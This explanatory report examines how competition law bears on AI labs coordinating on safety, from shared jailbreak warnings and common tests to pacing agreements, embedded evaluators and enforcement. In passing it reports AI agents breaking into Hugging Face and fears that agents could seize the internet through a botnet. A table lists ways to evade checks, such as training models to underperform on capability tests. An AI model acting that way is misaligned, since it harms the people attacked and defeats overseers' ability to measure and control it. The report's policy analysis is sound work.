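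Developers may look for the verifier that is easiest to pass. Suppose one verifier takes a month and fails one model in five, while another takes a week and fails one in 50. A lab in a hurry would choose the second, and the first would have to relax its standards or lose customers. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that sold mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies, which gave high ratings to many investments that later collapsed.

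Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a solution. Working with the state's regulator, the researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported pollution much more accurately, and the factories polluted less.

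A government could treat AI verifiers the same way, by collecting fees from the labs and assigning a verifier to each model. It would also need enough experts to repeat some of the tests. That would be difficult for CAISI if it is as short of resources as some of SAFA's planners believe, but repeating a small random sample would cost much less than testing every model.

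## What does competition law let rival labs agree on?

Rival labs can legally warn each other about flaws in their models and write a common safety test, but they can't agree on prices. The law is much less clear about agreements to hold back a finished model or to delay training the next one. Lawyers have few AI cases to rely on, so they reason from older ones about engineers, electrical conduit and car exhausts.

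### The American tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this ban would cover most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of proposals to slow AI development.

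Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. Companies can't defend these agreements by showing that the price was fair or that they meant well. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. For example, two drug companies that open a joint laboratory give up some rivalry, but they may produce a medicine that neither could have made alone.

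Both tests require an agreement. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its next training run, each acting alone, so section 1 doesn't apply to either decision. It would apply if each had promised the other to wait. The promise doesn't have to be secret or in writing. A court can infer it from what the companies say and do, but not merely from the fact that they acted alike.

Customers who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for six months. The loss would be $120 million, and the labs would owe $360 million plus the subscribers' legal fees.

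### The European test

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. An agreement with that object is illegal even without proof that it did harm, which is roughly how American courts treat price-fixing. The article's examples include agreements that limit "technical development", which fairly describes an agreement between labs to slow down together.

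European law also allows a defence that American law lacks. Companies can justify a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. If the defence fails, the European Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. OpenAI's maximum fine would be about $5 billion at its September rate of revenue. American labs also have to comply if their agreement affects customers in Europe.

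The table applies these tests to five possible agreements, from the safest to the riskiest.

| Agreement | Fairly settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Share a way past a model's safeguards | Legal if the labs stick to technical details | Warnings that reveal what an unreleased model can do |
| Adopt a common safety test | Legal if the process is fair and the test is optional | How much control the biggest labs can have over it |
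| Refuse to release models that fail | Each lab can refuse on its own | Whether labs can promise each other to refuse |
| Wait 90 days before training a successor | Each lab can wait on its own | Whether a court would even consider the safety reasons |
| Agree on prices | Illegal, and often a crime | Almost nothing |

### Sharing a way past a model's safeguards

If Google sends Anthropic a jailbreak it has found, both companies can fix their models and keep competing for the same customers. The closest official guidance is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce American competition law. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A legal analysis on Mondaq explains that the statement covered technical material, such as signs of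 an attack and ways to defend against it, rather than prices, costs, customers or business plans. A jailbreak is clearly technical material of this kind.

A warning about a dangerous ability is harder to classify, because rivals can also learn from it how far ahead a lab is. If Google warned Anthropic about an unreleased Gemini model, Anthropic might change its own launch date. Google could leave out the model's name and release date, or send the warning through an outsider who removes them. But Anthropic may take a vague warning less seriously.

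A sharing arrangement can also raise competition problems by excluding companies. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* cites an argument that Project Glasswing might break section 1. In that project, Anthropic gave a group of companies exclusive access to an early version of Mythos so that they could look for weaknesses in critical software. The argument applies less strongly to ordinary sharing, because a list of jailbreaks is worth far less to a business than exclusive access to a powerful model.

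### Adopting a common safety test

Companies have written safety standards together for more than a century, and courts usually judge this cooperation under the rule of reason. The US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Allied Tube* shows how standard-setting can go wrong.

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, had broken none of the association's rules, but still awarded a maker of plastic conduit $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples.

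Allied Tube argued that its conduct amounted to lobbying the governments that adopt the code, and lobbying is legal even when it is meant to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the vote took place in a private body with many members who had money at stake. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit consumers, provided the process keeps such members from biasing the result.

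Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore write a common test, but they would be unwise to control every vote on it. As AI Central points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. If the labs' planned standards authority chose a test that models with published weights could hardly pass, Meta might bring the same kind of claim as the plastic company. Including independent members and publishing the reasons for the test would make it easier to defend, although no court has said how many independent members are enough.

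Under the European Commission's more specific guidelines, a standard normally raises no competition problem if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, companies can use it on fair terms, and nobody has to follow it. The last condition is a problem for safety standards, because the lab that most needs a safety test may choose not to run it.

### Refusing to release models that fail

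A test has more effect if the labs promise to withhold any model that fails it, but that promise also creates the legal risk. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) shows how the risk depends on the way the labs commit. The risk is low if each lab decides for itself. If each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, who can order a halt, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct promise, but one lab's failure can still stop another lab's work. If the labs promise each other directly, a court may call the agreement a limit on output and condemn it outright.

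Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule that barred members from competing on price. It argued that cheap bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Courts can consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition is too dangerous for an industry.

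A lab's lawyers would therefore need a different argument. They could say that customers can't judge a model's safety for themselves, so a reliable minimum standard lets them buy with confidence while the labs compete on everything else. The engineers' case allows lawyers to argue that an agreement improves competition in this way.

This defence works better for some dangers than for others. A bank will buy more AI if it trusts the model not to leak its records, but probably not because the model refuses to help terrorists make a virus. An agreement is therefore hardest to defend by pointing to dangers to people who never bought the product, even though those dangers are the main reason to want one. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but a lab's lawyers can't count on that.

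In 1999 the European Commission accepted a similar promise from washing-machine makers, who together supplied most of the European market, to stop selling their least efficient models. The agreement reduced customers' choice, but the Commission found that the benefits of lower electricity use and pollution were worth several times the extra cost of the machines. More recent EU guidelines are stricter about counting benefits to people outside the market, so labs could not rely on public safety alone to justify an agreement.

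Labs would take a further risk by using the test against companies that hadn't agreed to it. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed the maker of a gas burner to sue after gas companies refused to supply homes that used it. An industry association had denied the burner its seal of approval, and the maker said its competitors had influenced the tests. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to keep unapproved models off their clouds, the developer of one could make a similar complaint.

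### Waiting 90 days before training a successor

Suppose that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree to wait 90 days after finishing one model before they train the next. They would still sell as many tokens as before, so they could argue that they hadn't limited output. Holland & Knight warns that this argument might fail, because an agreement to limit the quality or pace of production can also count as limiting output. Labs would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own training schedule.

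Two cases about cars are the nearest precedents. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of agreeing since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies had shared their patents and described the work as cooperation on a public problem. The government argued that the arrangement let each company avoid the expense of being first. The carmakers settled that year without a trial or an admission of guilt, and promised not to restrain one another's work on the controls. Because no court ruled on the accusation, labs can learn from the settlement what the government might attack, but not whether it would win.

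In the European case, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group all sold diesel cars that used AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful gases from the exhaust. The companies could clean the exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on how large the AdBlue tanks would be and how far a car could go between refills, so each knew the others wouldn't do better. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the others.

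This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development; the carmakers had not fixed prices. The Commission did not object to some of their other joint work, such as a standard shape for the opening of the AdBlue tank.

A lab could reply that the carmakers held back a cleaner product, while the labs would be holding back one that might be more dangerous. The difference is real, and it could persuade a court to consider the evidence instead of condemning the agreement outright. But newer models sometimes behave better than the ones they replace, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's simulation, so delaying every new model would also delay some safety improvements.

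A 90-day promise is also useless unless each lab can check that the others are keeping it. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best proof that the companies made an agreement.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

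Without leaked emails, the plaintiffs rely on Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, other executives' public support for it, and OpenAI's statement that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also cite Amodei's remark that the labs might need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove there was an agreement. Supporting a rival's essay is much vaguer than promising to stop work until a certain date, and working together on safety doesn't have to include a slowdown. But the case shows that a lab can end up in court even if the government has no interest in suing it.

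### Agreeing on prices

Rival labs can't agree on what to charge, whatever they plan to do with the revenue. The Justice Department treats price-fixing as a crime, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years.

Identical prices don't prove an agreement. In November, OpenAI cut the price of its best model, which then cost the same as Anthropic's again. The cut was legal if OpenAI simply saw Anthropic's price and matched it.

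A safety project can turn into price-fixing by accident. Suppose several labs fund a joint testing body through membership fees. Each lab can decide for itself whether to pass on the cost, but if they all agree to add a 2% "safety charge" to customers' bills, they have fixed part of the price.

### What protection can the labs get?

Until December 2024, companies could consult general guidelines on working with competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC had published in 2000. The agencies normally did not challenge a collaboration if its members together had no more than 20% of the market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. OpenAI and Anthropic are far too large to have qualified together, and the rule never covered agreements that are illegal outright. Smaller labs could still have used the guidelines to see which collaborations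 were safe, and any lab could have used them to see how the agencies judged the rest.

The Biden administration withdrew the earlier guidelines because it considered them outdated, given newer court decisions and business methods, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. It did not replace them. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover, the Justice Department announced. The agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and apparently had not issued them by early December.

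Four other kinds of protection are available, or could be:

| Protection | What a lab gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The 2014 cybersecurity statement | Reassurance about sharing technical warnings | Says nothing about release dates or the pace of development |
| The National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason and, after notice, no triple damages | Excludes many limits on members' own research |
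| A Justice Department business review | An answer about one specific plan | Doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs |
| A new statute | Potentially complete protection | Congress has to pass it |

The 2014 statement only describes how the agencies intend to use their own powers. According to Mondaq, a court may find such guidance persuasive in a case brought by a customer or a state, but doesn't have to follow it. Congress gave stronger protection in 2015, when it passed a law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating competition law. That law expired in September 2025, and Congress first revived it only temporarily, so a lab needs to check that it is still in force before relying on it.

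The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and has since expanded, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify both agencies within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only the actual loss. In the earlier example, the labs would owe $120 million instead of $360 million.

This would suit labs that wanted to build a cybersecurity test together. It would do little to protect an agreement to wait 90 days, because the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members research on their own. Congress extended the Act to standards bodies in 2004, but the limit on damages for these bodies doesn't extend to the companies that take part. If the labs' planned authority qualified, the limit would cover it but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

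A lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review of its plan. The lab describes the plan, and the department says whether it would currently sue. The department can change its mind later, and it won't review an agreement that is already in operation. Reviews often take months, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic the federal antitrust agencies promised answers within seven days for urgent health projects. They could promise equally fast answers to requests about a dangerous jailbreak or a new test.

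States can bring their own cases whatever the Justice Department decides. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia oppose special exceptions for particular industries and prefer to examine the facts of each agreement, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

Having an official sit in on the talks wouldn't by itself protect the labs from competition law. In a 1940 case about gasoline prices, oil companies said that federal officials had known about and approved their plan. The Supreme Court answered that officials could not give them immunity without authority from Congress. So the labs should not assume that the President's signature on the White House Accord protects anything they later agree among themselves.

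One law, the Defense Production Act, gives the President such authority. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors to deal with a threat to national defence, and companies that follow the agreed plan gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to organise medical supplies. An administration that saw AI as a similar threat could try to use the Act, but President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

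### The dispute over an exemption

In September 2026, Amodei asked the government to help labs discuss their plans with each other, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The argument for a waiver is that a lab's lawyers may block even useful cooperation if it carries a small chance of years in court. Felstead (2025) made the same point about joint testing and shared resources in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

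The labs don't fully agree on how much legal protection they need to work together. Two days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company wouldn't wait for an exemption. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the labs' joint work to airlines helping each other with safety. That comparison suits warnings about flaws, but airlines would have a harder time defending an agreement to delay buying better planes.

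Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of any request for relief. He thinks the labs want barriers that keep out challengers, and said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the labs of wanting to suspend the law so they could form a cartel, as Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports.

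Stanley Woodward, who oversees competition cases at the Justice Department, was more open. He said on 17 September that his department was considering an update to the cybersecurity guidance, and that any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting. None had asked for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. If so, at least some companies wanted permission to do much more than talk to each other.

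Two officials from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, who ran the FTC, said that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that labs don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety.

Kanter is probably right about sharing jailbreaks and writing tests. His answer is less convincing for a joint delay, because the legal risk is real and a lab that waits alone can fall behind close competitors. Khan's answer has a similar gap, since a customer can sue over a defective product only after it has caused damage. Ferguson's suspicion is also reasonable, because the companies asking for permission to slow down have the most to lose if a rival catches up.

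In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of unnamed outside experts on competition law. Nearly all opposed a special exemption from Congress, and the most common view was that guidance or prompt business reviews would help. One expert doubted that, after the engineers' case, agencies could weigh safety against competition. If that expert is right, new guidance can make it legally safer for labs to share warnings but can't make a joint delay legal.

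Congress could avoid the problem by ordering the labs to do what they would otherwise have to agree on. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. The labs can also legally lobby together for such a law. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block the release of any model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control.

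A government order under that bill could replace a promise between labs to withhold a dangerous model, but not a promise to wait 90 days before training the next one, because the power Ghaffary describes applies to releases.

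## Could the labs agree to slow down together?

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have all backed slowing AI development, but they haven't agreed on what each company would have to stop doing. OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed some training on their own. The labs would lose much less by waiting together than by waiting alone, provided each could tell that the others were also waiting.

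### The proposals

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development, also called recursive self-improvement, means using AI models to build better AI models. Nearly half of the early signatories, including Amodei, worked at Anthropic.

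The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI replied just as tentatively that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

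By September the requests were more urgent. A statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the labs had a shared set of safety standards.

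Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. His plan had three steps:

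1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination between labs.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance without checks. They would need government help with the parts that competition law makes risky.
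3. **Coordination between governments.** The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's, and find ways to verify it.

Anthropic could take only the first step by itself, and promised to do so. Altman made the same promise that day, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law requiring risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. The law would also let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. After finishing a much stronger model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help improve later ones. The lab could still use the model for safety work during that time, and an agency could lengthen the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

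Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They argue for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Amodei's waiting period would instead limit how quickly models improve. Two labs could therefore both support "pacing" and still disagree about whether a particular model was allowed.

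### What each lab has done alone

OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI says a training pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It still released GPT-6 Astra that month, so customers may not have noticed these pauses.

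Anthropic has gone further in public. It is delaying its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks and has started a 14-day version of the waiting period. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100 others. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

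These steps probably gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated their effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. In the model, the six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep working during those weeks, so they may have better methods by the time pretraining starts.

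| Waiting period, if a lab kept it up | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain. Those for the longer wait are based on two generous assumptions, that the wait starts in January 2027 and that it covers every small improvement to a model.

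Google doesn't seem to have slowed down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was postponing its next model.

### What waiting costs

Anthropic was taking in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a lab of that size launches its next model six weeks late. The cost depends on four assumptions:

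- Without the new model, its sales stay at $1.3 billion a week.
- The new model would have raised those sales by 5%.
- If rivals don't wait, 10% of its existing sales move to them during the six weeks.
- Half of the sales that moved stay with the rivals for another year.

| Lost sales | The lab waits alone | All labs wait |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spending on the new model | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
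| Sales that move to rivals for six weeks | $0.8 billion | $0 |
| Sales that stay with rivals for another year | $3.4 billion | $0 |
| **Total** | **$4.6 billion** | **$0.4 billion** |

Waiting alone costs a lab more than ten times as much as waiting together with the other labs, mostly because some customers leave and don't come back. If every lab waits, customers have no newer model to switch to, so the labs lose only the extra spending.

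The 10% figure is a guess and may be too high. Among OpenRouter's customers, who can switch unusually easily, Anthropic has lost an average of roughly 6% of its share to OpenAI every six weeks this year. If only 5% of sales moved, waiting alone would cost $2.5 billion, still about six times as much as waiting together.

The lab would save little on computing by serving fewer customers, because it has already promised to pay for most of its capacity. A longer delay could also cost disproportionately more. Anthropic relies so heavily on its newest models that if it alone waited six months, it would have almost nothing new to sell.

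A 14-day wait is about as much as one would expect from a lab that warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. Even an agreement with OpenAI wouldn't lower the cost to the figure in the "all wait" column if Google continued, because both labs would lose customers to Google.

### What would the agreement limit?

Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals the industry has discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. An agreement could limit how much computing labs use, what their models can do, how they use models internally, or when they release them. A lab could find a way around each of these limits.

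| Limit | What an inspector would check | How a lab could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | Chips, electricity and records of what the computers ran | Record research as work for customers |
| Capability | Scores on agreed tests | Train the model to do badly on the tests |
| Use in the lab's own research | Which models researchers used, and for what | Call the research safety work |
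| Release | The date the model went on sale | Use the model internally while customers wait |

A release limit is the easiest to check, because anyone can see when a model goes on sale, but it is probably the least useful. A lab could spend the delay using its best model to build a better one, in which case the agreement would delay customers' access without slowing AI development.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing that labs use for AI research. Chips are physical, so inspectors can count them, and the labs wouldn't have to agree first on which abilities are dangerous. It would be harder for inspectors to tell what the chips are used for. A lab such as Anthropic, which uses one pool of computers for customers and research, could exceed the cap by counting some of its experiments as customer work, unless inspectors could see the records of individual jobs. It could also find better methods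 and build a stronger model with the same amount of computing.

Amodei would rather block models that cross a capability threshold unless their safety has improved to match. Capability is closer than size to what people are worried about, because a small model may be more dangerous than a large one. But he doesn't propose any thresholds. Lifland also doubts that regulators can avoid disputed judgements about whether a model is safe enough, given how little anyone knows about measuring the risk.

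OpenAI's memo measures capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is precise, but a lab could keep it steady and still make an agent much more capable by training it to use tools or work for longer. Labs would also have to agree on which texts to use, since models score better on text they were trained on.

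The waiting period directly targets recursive self-improvement, but its exemption for safety work is a large loophole. Researchers could use a new model to stop agents from giving up halfway through a task and call this reliability research, although it would also make the agents more capable. A lab could also release many small upgrades and say that none was "significantly" stronger than the last. To prevent this, the agreement could compare each model with the one the lab was using 90 days earlier, rather than with the previous upgrade.

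The best agreement would probably combine a waiting period with a cap on research computing. If a lab relabelled its research as safety work, the computing it used would still count toward the cap.

### Who would notice a lab cheating?

An outside observer would have trouble catching a lab that used a new model on day five of a 14-day wait. Someone with access to the lab's internal records could find out quickly, which is why Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing.

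Anthropic and OpenAI have both started giving evaluators access. Anthropic described its terms in October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI described its terms in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
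| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto reports | Evaluators publish independently |
| What the lab can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

METR's access at Anthropic looks broader, although Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's evaluators bring a wider range of skills, but what they can see depends on their agreed scopes. An evaluator whose scope covered only finished models might never see how researchers were using an unfinished one.

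The right to delay a report could also weaken a pacing agreement. If METR found that a lab had broken a 60-day wait but published the finding two months later, the lab would already have benefited. The agreement could fix this by letting evaluators tell the other labs immediately whether a lab had complied and publish the details later. METR already works inside both companies, so it could do this if its contracts allowed it to share that one fact.

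Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argues that the comparison leaves out the most important part, which is that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them. METR can embarrass a lab but can't fine it or stop a training run.

### What would happen to a lab that cheated?

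*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, describes four ways to make labs stop when a model shows dangerous abilities:

| Version | Why a lab would stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Customers may not care |
| Agreement between labs | It promised the others | The others may have no good way to punish it |
| Shared auditor | All members pause if any model fails | A careful lab loses time because of a careless one |
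| Law | The government requires it | Congress has to pass it |

The third version would give every lab a reason to care about its rivals' safety. It would also give a lab with a finished model a strong reason to dispute a rival's test result, since the result could stop its own work. Competition law is most likely to cause trouble for the second and third versions.

The penalty for cheating has to be large. On the assumptions used above, a lab that secretly went ahead could take about $4.2 billion in sales from a similar lab that waited. If inspectors had only a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $8.4 billion to make cheating unprofitable. A fine as small as California's wouldn't deter the lab, but a ban on releasing the model might, because it would remove the reason for cheating.

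If one lab cheated, another could punish it without a regulator by ending its own wait, but that would also end the slowdown. It would be better if the cheater could be punished while the other labs kept waiting. This is a strong reason to prefer a law, as Amodei does.

### Would a slowdown protect the leading labs?

David Sacks has accused the labs of wanting a cartel and called Amodei's proposed rules regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, similarly objects to rules that only companies with large legal teams can afford to follow. Freedom Bunker quotes him asking who would oversee the officials with the power to shut down an AI.

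Amodei responds to the first point that the law would cover only frontier companies. A waiting period could even help challengers, because it would apply to models much stronger than earlier ones. A smaller lab catching up with Claude might not have to wait, while Anthropic would. A cap on computing could hurt challengers if it stopped them from ever training models as large as the leaders'. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to dismiss. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions, and companies would presumably also need a way to appeal.

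Mark Zuckerberg thinks labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra gives his view some support, since no law required it. But those incentives didn't stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused its training only afterwards. A lab may also be careful about its own products and still want to move faster than is safe for everyone else.

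Jensen Huang of Nvidia joined Zuckerberg in opposing the labs' plan for a standards authority with federal oversight. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use for training, so a cap on computing could reduce its sales. A waiting period would threaten Nvidia less, because labs could use their chips to serve customers or do safety research in the meantime.

Karpf is suspicious for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. The leader does benefit from a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current positions. But that is a reason to have someone else set the rules, not to continue the race, and Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse.

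### Would China take the lead?

In September, President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

A lead of that size leaves room for a short slowdown. If a 60- to 90-day waiting period delayed American labs by about two months, which is Lifland's estimate of the delay to automating AI research, it would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead. This assumes that Chinese labs wouldn't slow down at all. But they might if they depend on copying American models, because they would have to wait for a new model to copy.

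Amodei also wants to hold China back by restricting its access to advanced chips and preventing model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

These measures make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. China's Global Times newspaper described his proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep the country out of global decisions about the technology. It is difficult to ask a government to cooperate while trying to cut off its chip supply. Narrower cooperation may still be possible. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

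### Is pacing too weak?

Some critics think Amodei's plan is far too timid. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the 14-day wait is like slowing to 85, when the driver should stop. He supposes it might take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to extremely powerful AI, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

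Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He would resume research only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would have to wait for the benefits, such as new medicines.

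Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown would have to include China. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If Lifland's model is roughly right, even the 60- to 90-day wait would provide less than half of that extra time, so Amodei's goal would require a longer wait, or much stricter limits alongside this one.
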